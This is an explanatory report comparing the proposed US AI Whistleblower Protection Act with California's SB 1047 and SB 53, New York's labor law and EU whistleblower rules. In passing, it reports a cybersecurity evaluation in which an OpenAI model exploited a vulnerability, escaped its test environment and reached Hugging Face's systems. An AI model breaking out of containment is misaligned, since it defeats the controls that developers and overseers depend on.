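# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act compared with state, European and company whistleblower rules for AI

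## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill before the United States Congress. It would bar employers from punishing workers who report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses or serious public dangers connected with artificial intelligence. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 as S. 1792. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a companion bill, H.R. 3460, in the House. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for the AI industry. American states, the European Union and AI companies have rules that partly overlap with it.

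Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people for making a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law covers because of its content, its recipient and the whistleblower's belief. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats and other punishment. The rules differ in whom they protect, what a whistleblower may report and to whom, how the whistleblower proves retaliation, and what a whistleblower who wins receives.

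### The gap in existing law

Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this pattern from nuclear energy in 1978 through airlines in 2000 to Wall Street in 2010. AI has no such law. The existing laws mostly protect reports of particular kinds of illegal conduct, so they are poorly suited to AI, where many of the dangers that worry researchers involve no illegal conduct.

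*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only from government employees.

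Contracts made the gap worse. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. According to Luskin, whistleblowers also alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

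In Senator Chris Coons' press release announcing the bill, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the sponsors base their case on restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which they say discourage AI workers from going to the federal government. Coons, a Delaware Democrat, adds that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public do.

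### Who may report, what, and to whom

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whom it calls "covered individuals". Its ban on retaliation would apply to any employer engaged in commerce that pays such a person for work. The bill sets no threshold of size, revenue or computing power, so it would cover a bank that uses AI as well as a company that trains the largest models.

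The Act would protect two kinds of report, the first of which concerns an "AI violation". This can be any breach of federal law or regulation related to the development, deployment or use of AI. Breaches of state AI law do not count. The term also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no statute forbids the conduct.

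The other kind of report concerns an "AI security vulnerability," meaning "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. For these reports, the technology must match or exceed the state of the art at the time.

The bill would protect workers who report conduct they "reasonably believe" to be a violation or vulnerability, even if they turn out to be wrong. It takes this standard, and much else, from the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation complaints, interpreted that law in *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025). On OSHA's reading, the worker must sincerely hold the belief, and it must be reasonable for someone with the same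 training and experience in the same circumstances.

The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. It does not list journalists or the general public as recipients. Workers who testify or assist in an official investigation would also be protected. The money-laundering statute, reproduced in OMB.report's *AMLA 31 U.S.C. 5323 (g)(j)*, protects reports to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The AI bill omits the word "Federal", so a worker could argue that a state agency is also a proper recipient.

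### How a worker would prove and enforce a claim

A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The complaint would follow the procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers in the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (49 U.S.C. § 42121(b)). The department notifies the employer, which may respond in writing and present statements from witnesses. The department must dismiss the complaint without a full investigation unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment.

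The department then has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker's complaint, it issues a preliminary order for relief. Either side has 30 days to object and request a hearing before an administrative law judge. An objection suspends any payment but not reinstatement, so the worker can return to the job while the case continues. If returning would be unwise, OSHA may instead order the employer to resume the worker's pay and benefits without reinstatement. After a hearing, the department has 120 days to issue a final order, and the losing side has 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

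The burden of proof favors the worker. Under the contributing-factor standard, the worker must show that the report more likely than not played some part in the employer's decision. Evidence can include close timing, shifting explanations or hostility toward the report. The worker need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate, as the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* in 2024. The employer can then defend itself by showing, with "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. OSHA takes this to mean evidence that this is highly probable or reasonably certain.

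In a January 2026 dispute, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the bill had been law and her objections had qualified as a protected disclosure, the timing alone could have justified opening an investigation. If she had then shown that the objections played some part in her dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove to the higher standard that it would have fired her anyway.

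If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court, where either side can have a jury. The department's time limits for the investigation, objections and final order add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing, so a contested case could easily take longer than 180 days. OSHA maintains that once the department issues a final decision, even a late one, the worker can no longer start a new case in district court.

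The bill is less clear about the burdens of proof in that court. It applies the aviation law's burdens to complaints filed with the Labor Department, but its provisions on court actions cover only juries and time limits. The bill forbids punishment "because of" a report, and an employer could argue that those words require a stricter test of causation before a jury. Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, prevents that argument by expressly applying the aviation burdens to court actions, and one added sentence would do the same in this bill.

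A worker who wins a case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal and expert costs. The department or court could add any other appropriate remedy. Workers could not sign these rights away in a contract, and an employer could not force them into arbitration first. The bill offers no financial award for the information a worker reports. It also lacks two protections in the money-laundering statute: a duty on officials to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and a clause that preserves the worker's rights under other federal and state laws.

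### The 90-day deadline

The bill sets no deadline of its own for a worker's first complaint, but it adopts the aviation procedure, which requires filing within 90 days of the violation. OSHA applies the 90-day deadline under the money-laundering law, whose wording on this point is nearly identical to the bill's. The longer time limits printed in the bill apply only to an action "under paragraph (1)(B)", which is the lawsuit in federal court. For that lawsuit, a worker has six years from the retaliation, or three years from when they knew or should have known the material facts, with an outer limit of ten years.

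Missing the 90-day deadline would ordinarily end the case, because a worker can go to district court only after filing a complaint and then waiting 180 days. The six-year limit therefore helps only workers who met the 90-day one. The 90 days start when the worker learns, or should have learned, of the employer's decision, and OSHA can make exceptions, for instance for someone who filed in time with the wrong agency. Even so, 90 days is short for a person who has just lost a job and may still be negotiating a severance agreement. The antitrust whistleblower law uses the same procedure but gives workers 180 days (OSHA, 2023).

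*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a detailed critique of the bill, lists the six-year limit in its comparison with best practice but leaves out the 90 days. It also treats the six-year and three-year periods as alternatives, with the later date deciding. Taken literally, the bill bars a suit once either period has run, so the earlier date would decide. The paper's reading is probably the better one, since the ten-year limit would otherwise never come into play.

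### The main criticisms

Gitau and colleagues wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it.

Gitau and colleagues would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the bill. A federal employee need only report a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues argue that an AI worker would have to establish both the danger and that the employer responded inadequately, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as a defense. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they expect the courts to need years to settle what it means.

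The reasonable-belief rule resolves much of this problem. The worker would have to prove only that a reasonable person with the same expertise could have thought the response inadequate, and a token measure would seldom make that belief unreasonable. The wording about failure to respond also has a plausible purpose, since it separates a company that ignores a hazard from one that is already dealing with it. The sponsors' press release describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers", so the wording was probably deliberate.

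The rule does not help with a first warning, though. An engineer who notices a danger and tells a supervisor the same day has little reason to believe that the company has failed to respond, because it has not yet had the chance. If the company fired the engineer for that warning, it could argue that the bill did not apply. This is a serious gap in a law meant to encourage early reports, and deleting the phrase would close it.

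Independent organizations test AI models before release, often through unpaid partnerships with the developer. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at these organizations have no employment relationship with the developer and so no protection against it. The bill would still protect them against the evaluation organization, which is their employer, because nothing in the bill requires the reported violation to be the employer's own. If the organization fired a researcher for telling a regulator about the developer's conduct, the ban on retaliation would apply.

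The developer could still cut off the evaluator's access or press for the researcher's removal. The Act also would not protect a report to the developer's staff, because internal reports must go to someone at the worker's own employer. The critics would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

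Equity matters because it makes up much of AI workers' pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The bill provides double "back pay" but doesn't mention equity, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not wages. The critics accept that the bill probably lets a worker recover vested equity and include unvested equity in back pay or damages, but they object that this is uncertain.

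OSHA's reading of the money-laundering law supports the more generous view, since it allows back pay to include bonuses and lost contributions to profit-sharing plans. If a court excluded equity, doubling the cash part of that median salary would give about $480,000 to $625,000 for a year out of work, close to one year's full pay. That would replace a typical engineer's income but do little to deter the employer. It would fall well short for a senior employee with several years of unvested grants. Naming equity in the bill, as the critics propose, would make clear that it counts.

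The bill's largest omission is protection for public disclosure. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, but even under the bill, a promise never to criticize OpenAI in public could still have bound him. The bill's ban on waiving rights covers only the rights it creates, which concern reports to government and to the employer. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public after official or internal reports bring no adequate action, when a danger is imminent and serious, or when the usual channels would be futile. This protection would not cover classified information.

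They concede that such a right would be unprecedented in the United States. That is fair for private-sector workers, although in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld protection for a federal air marshal who had spoken to a reporter. The best argument for the bill as it stands is that a worker may go to any member of Congress, who can raise the matter in public. Publishing news of a security lapse could also help a thief, which is a good reason to keep such reports in official channels. That reason is weaker when officials have heard of a danger and done nothing.

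Some of the critics' other proposals duplicate parts of the aviation procedure. They ask for court orders that would keep workers in their jobs during a case, but preliminary reinstatement does nearly the same thing. Its weakness is enforcement. The Labor Department believes district courts can enforce these orders, but OSHA acknowledges a contrary decision from the federal appeals court in New York, *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006). The critics also want the law to presume retaliation when punishment follows within 90 days of a report. Close timing can already satisfy the initial showing, though the worker must still prove the connection between the report and the punishment at a hearing.

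Their proposal on confidentiality agreements is more persuasive because it addresses the problem the sponsors set out to solve. The bill would make such agreements unenforceable against protected reports, but companies could keep the clauses in their contracts, where they would still deter workers who do not know their rights. Gitau and colleagues would copy an existing SEC rule that forbids companies to impede reports to that agency. They would also add fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, criminal penalties, and protection for workers whose visas depend on the employer. Luskin would extend the definition of an AI violation to cover a company's breach of its own safety rules, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024 as an example.

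### Supporters and status

The bill has support from both parties. Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz joined Grassley and Coons at its introduction, and BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists Democrat Elissa Slotkin as a later cosponsor. The American Institute of Physics page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists six Democratic cosponsors and one Republican in the House. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, wrote later in 2025 to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, to urge support for the bill. They argued that past disclosures had often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

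Cassidy's committee received S. 1792 on the day it was introduced. In July 2026 PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, another tracking page, still showed the bill there with no hearings or other activity. As of December 2026 it has not become law. Its sponsors have also looked to larger bills. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of the defense bill. Obernolte co-wrote the broader AI proposal covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

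S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse if the 119th Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start over in committee.

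## How do California's and New York's rules differ from the federal bill?

California's legislature has passed two bills with whistleblower protections for AI workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 protects far fewer people than the federal bill would, but it imposes duties on companies that the federal bill does not. New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, so workers there rely on a general labor law that is broader than SB 53 in some respects.

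### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on companies that trained the largest AI models, defined as those that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have protected whistleblowers employed by the developer or its contractors. Its definition of an employee also included corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant, broadly, mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack or a crime by an AI model, or something comparably grave.

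Workers could have reported a breach of the bill's safety duties. They could also have reported that an AI model of any size posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The ban on retaliation covered only reports to the state Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner. Developers would have had to run an anonymous internal channel, also open to their contractors' staff, but the section did not expressly ban retaliation for using it.

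A worker who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary order, and the Attorney General could have sued for damages and penalties. Either official could also have published a complaint in the public interest, after removing confidential or dangerous details. SB 53 does not include this power.

Governor Newsom (2024) explained his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message* without mentioning whistleblowers. He objected to how the bill selected models for regulation. He wrote that a test based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

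### How SB 53 became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener revived the whistleblower protections from his earlier bill, SB 1047, in SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version of the bill, which contained little besides those protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. That version protected any employee of a developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. Employees could report a "critical risk" to the Attorney General, federal authorities or any colleague with authority to investigate.

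Before Newsom signed SB 53 in September, legislators replaced "employee" with "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The wording closely follows SB 1047, where it extended protection to contractors and advisers outside the company, but in SB 53 it excludes most of the company's own staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

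Legislators narrowed other terms too. The March version counted any sufficiently destructive cyberattack, but the final law counts only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also requires a colleague who receives an internal report to be a covered employee. Legislators broadened the law in other ways, lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 and adding safety and transparency duties whose breach a worker can report.

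### Who may report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its whistleblower rules in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the state Labor Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The rules apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, but it will remain far smaller than the number of employers covered by the federal bill, which applies to almost any employer.

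Covered employees may report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company need not have broken any law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does one of these things:

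- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the risk of a criminal directing a model to carry out a cyberattack, however much damage the attack could do. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

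SB 53 is more generous than the federal bill in one respect, because it does not require the company to have failed to respond to the danger. It therefore protects a covered employee's first warning to a supervisor.

All other employees rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects employees across industries who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use section 1102.5 to report breaches of SB 53.

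SB 53 makes that right more useful by turning several safety practices into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any employee can report that the company has broken its own rules. Luskin wants Congress to add this protection to the federal bill. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team who believes the company has misled the public about such a risk could therefore report that as a violation.

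If the company has said nothing about the danger and broken no rule, neither statute protects that engineer for warning of it. Contractors aren't protected even when they report violations, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a particularly serious limitation because AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. SB 1047 would have protected many contractors, and the federal bill would protect independent contractors generally.

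The term "covered employee" is also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that it could mean only a few members of the safety team or a large share of the staff. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident supports a fairly broad reading because it includes theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behavior, even if the theft damages only property. Someone who works to prevent such thefts could reasonably claim to be responsible for addressing that risk.

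For example, an employee on OpenAI's evaluation team who foresaw its model's escape into Hugging Face's systems would probably have been a covered employee, and the escape arguably fits two of the categories above. But the employee would also have needed either to have reasonable cause to believe that the danger could reach the casualty or damage threshold, or to identify a violation, such as a departure from OpenAI's published framework. The federal bill would also require a substantial danger, but it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

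### Where a report may go

Under California's SB 53, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The ambiguity should not matter much, because the US Attorney General would qualify as a federal authority, and SB 53 elsewhere requires the Attorney General to report to California's legislature, which suggests that the term means the state office.

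Luskin's doubt about Congress is more important. SB 53 does not say whether a senator or representative is a "federal authority", whereas the federal bill names members and committees of Congress. SB 53 also does not include the Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected reports, even though companies must send it their incident reports. Under section 1102.5 an employee can report a violation to that office, but a covered employee who reports only a danger should go to the Attorney General. Like the federal bill, SB 53 does not protect disclosure to the press or the public.

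SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Senate Judiciary Committee explains that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The Institute for Law & AI understates these protections when it writes that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement. Protection is weaker after the initial review, when the Attorney General may pass a report to the governor, the legislature or other agencies. Officials must weigh trade secrets and security before they do this, but the law does not mention the employee's identity.

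Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These rules make it harder for managers to suppress a warning and for directors to claim later that they never heard of it.

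SB 53's internal reporting process has two flaws. First, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who was sincere but lacked good grounds could therefore use the process properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them. Second, SB 53 does not forbid the company from trying to identify employees who use the process.

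The other flaw comes from the late change to the list of recipients. If a company's lawyers run the channel, they may have no authority over the employee and no responsibility for safety incidents. In that case, a report of danger made to them falls outside the literal terms of the ban. A court would probably avoid that result because SB 53 calls for a liberal reading, but legislators could remove the doubt by deleting the word "covered".

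### Proof and remedies

SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor standard and burdens of proof as the federal bill. It expressly applies them in court, while the federal bill is unclear about whether they apply there. SB 53 does not require workers to complain to an agency first, so they do not face the federal bill's 90-day deadline for doing so. It sets no deadline of its own, so California's general time limits apply.

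Workers can also seek quick help from a court, which may issue a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. This protection is firmer than the federal bill's preliminary reinstatement, which a court may decline to enforce.

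SB 53 is weakest in what it awards a whistleblower who wins. It authorizes attorney's fees but does not mention back pay, compensation for distress or punitive damages. The federal bill expressly provides for back pay and compensatory damages. It would also bar forced arbitration, whereas SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, as Luskin notes.

How much this matters depends on other California law, because SB 53 lets workers combine its remedies with those under all other state laws. The Institute for Law & AI expects workers who win their cases to receive damages. Luskin, though critical of the statute, points out that California courts already let workers sue if their dismissal violates public policy. A fired safety researcher could argue that SB 53 states such a policy. That argument would be less help to a researcher who was demoted or sidelined.

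California's penalties for retaliation are unlikely to deter a large company. Section 1102.5 lets the state fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to failures such as a missing safety document or a false statement, not to retaliation.

### Is the protection an illusion?

Winshell's title calls the protections an illusion, and Luskin predicts that the law's qualifications will make it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law fails most workers at AI companies. They add that many harms that concern the public, such as biased hiring tools and damage to children's mental health, fall far below its threshold.

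Some of the criticism overstates the problem. A worker needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, though Luskin suggests the worker would have to show that it really was. The law also does not require a critical safety incident before a worker can report a concern, contrary to Luskin's objection. It uses that term to define whose job is covered. The law protects reports of violations too, which Ronickher and Rothberg overlook when they write that it protects only reports of catastrophic risk.

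The case for SB 53 is that it requires companies to act before anyone suffers retaliation. The federal bill has no counterpart to the anonymous channel, the monthly updates or the reports to directors. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year. It forbids companies from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, while the federal bill would only make such terms unenforceable.

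The state rules protect safety researchers employed by large developers, in some ways better than the federal bill would. They give contractors almost no protection. Other employees' protection is somewhere in between, depending on whether they can connect a danger to a breach of law. The federal bill would most help contractors and these other employees.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. This should give some idea of how many people use the law, though the Attorney General need not include reports from employees who relied on section 1102.5.

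### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included whistleblower protections, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators removed them in an amendment before the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill largely rewritten, using California's law as the base, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

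The rewrite did not restore the whistleblower protections. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which became law in March 2026, closely follows SB 53's safety and transparency rules but has no equivalent of its whistleblower chapter. It repeats several of SB 53's opening findings but omits the finding that whistleblower protections are a key instrument of transparency. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives individuals no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

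The most important of those laws is section 740 of New York's Labor Law. It covers former employees and individual independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. The Institute for Law & AI says the law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when no one has broken the law and only one person is at risk. A contractor who tests AI models in New York may therefore have more protection than one in California, although New York wrote its law for workers in general.

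In January 2026, Ronickher and Rothberg called California the "high-water mark" among the states, with workers elsewhere relying on general anti-retaliation laws. That description is fair for laws written specifically for AI, but New York's general law protects a wider range of people who report a danger. New York's law has less practical effect because many of the leading AI companies are in California.

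In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) explains that workers can file confidentially and anonymously. She addressed the appeal to anyone with inside knowledge and did not name a company. Her office can act on fraud, hacking and violations of state data-security law, and from January it can also act on breaches of the RAISE Act. In November she created a unit to protect New Yorkers from AI harms, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026).

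The portal makes reporting safer, but it creates no new right against retaliation. If an employer identifies and punishes the person who filed a complaint, that person must still rely on section 740 or another existing law.

### The federal bill and California's two measures compared

| | Federal bill (pending) | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is protected** | Current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any employer | Employees of large-model developers and their contractors; officers; some contractors and unpaid advisers | Covered employees of frontier developers; other employees through section 1102.5 |
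| **What they may report** | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security vulnerabilities | Breaches of the bill's safety duties; unreasonable risk of critical harm | Covered employees: danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53. Others: violations of law |
| **To whom** | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, or a supervisor or other responsible person at the company | State Attorney General or Labor Commissioner; anonymous internal channel | Covered employees: Attorney General, federal authority, supervisor, or covered colleague with authority; anonymous channel at large developers |
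| **How they prove retaliation** | Contributing-factor standard, but unclear whether it applies in court | No rule stated | Contributing-factor standard, expressly including in court |
| **What a successful worker receives** | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs | Temporary court orders; damages and penalties in suits by the Attorney General | Court orders and attorney's fees; damages only through other state law |

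## What do European law and company policies add?

European Union law sometimes protects a worker who goes to the press, which neither the federal bill nor SB 53 does. It also covers more people and makes retaliation easier to prove, but it protects only reports about breaches of law. Company policies can cover dangers that involve no breach of law, but workers can seldom enforce the policies.

### The Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

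The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on an existing whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, rather than detailed rules of its own. Article 87 applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (Springlex, *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, 2024). This protection began on August 2, 2026. Before then, the Directive protected workers who reported concerns about AI only if those concerns fell within a field it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection.

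The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also covers former workers, job applicants, people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation over it.

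The Directive may also help outside evaluators, whom the federal bill would leave exposed to retaliation by the developer. It lets workers report breaches at other organizations they deal with through work. It also bans retaliation, including canceling a contract, against both the whistleblower and the organization they work for. A developer that cut off an evaluator's access after a report might therefore have broken the law, though a court would have to decide whether these rules cover an unpaid partnership.

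Workers may report conduct that is unlawful or that uses a loophole to defeat the purpose of the rules. They may also report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to. As under the federal bill, they are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for their belief. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive and the AI Act gives the example of an employee who reports poor cybersecurity around a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate security for such models.

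Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may instead report directly to a national authority, which has the same deadlines but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

A worker who has reported to an authority may go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time. A worker may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt a similar rule.

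Under the European Directive, a worker need only show that they made a report and then suffered some detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". The American contributing-factor standard requires the worker to prove a link between the report and the punishment. This difference matters most when a company waits before retaliating. A researcher dismissed a year after reporting a concern, with no hostile emails as evidence, could easily lose in the United States but would still benefit from the presumption in Europe. The employer's burden may be lighter in Europe, though, because the Directive does not require clear and convincing evidence.

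National law determines what a successful worker receives. The Directive requires full compensation, access to temporary relief and penalties that deter retaliation, but its articles set no amounts and do not mention reinstatement. Koivula and Koch list reinstatement and full back pay as remedies, with additional damages in some countries. Workers cannot sign away their rights under the Directive, even in an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach covered by the Directive.

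### Reporting to the AI Office

On November 24, 2025, the European Commission opened the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* at its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. People can use it if they have a professional connection to a company that provides such models, or other AI systems within the office's remit. They can report in any EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

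According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it has authority over the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool opened, expected whistleblowers to have the strongest protection when reporting to national authorities. The Directive gives the same protection to people who report to EU bodies, so that view now looks too cautious for matters that the AI Office supervises. Anonymous whistleblowers also keep their protection if the company later identifies them.

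### The limits of European protection

The Directive has no equivalent of the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger". Even its rule on public disclosure would not free someone like Kokotajlo to discuss a danger that breaks no law. The AI Act narrows this gap for the most capable models, because Article 55 also requires their providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger could therefore itself breach the Act.

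However, Koivula and Koch find it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters because a model can do harm before its release, as in the Hugging Face incident.

A recent change to the AI Act has also reduced what workers can report for now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most duties on high-risk AI systems days before they were due to apply. Companies now have until December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices.

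An engineer who finds serious flaws in a hiring system therefore cannot yet report a breach of those duties. The engineer could argue that a breach is very likely once the duties apply, but the company would reply that it still has a year to fix the system. A report based on data protection law would be safer. The delay does not affect the duties on providers of general-purpose models, so it matters less to workers at the leading AI developers.

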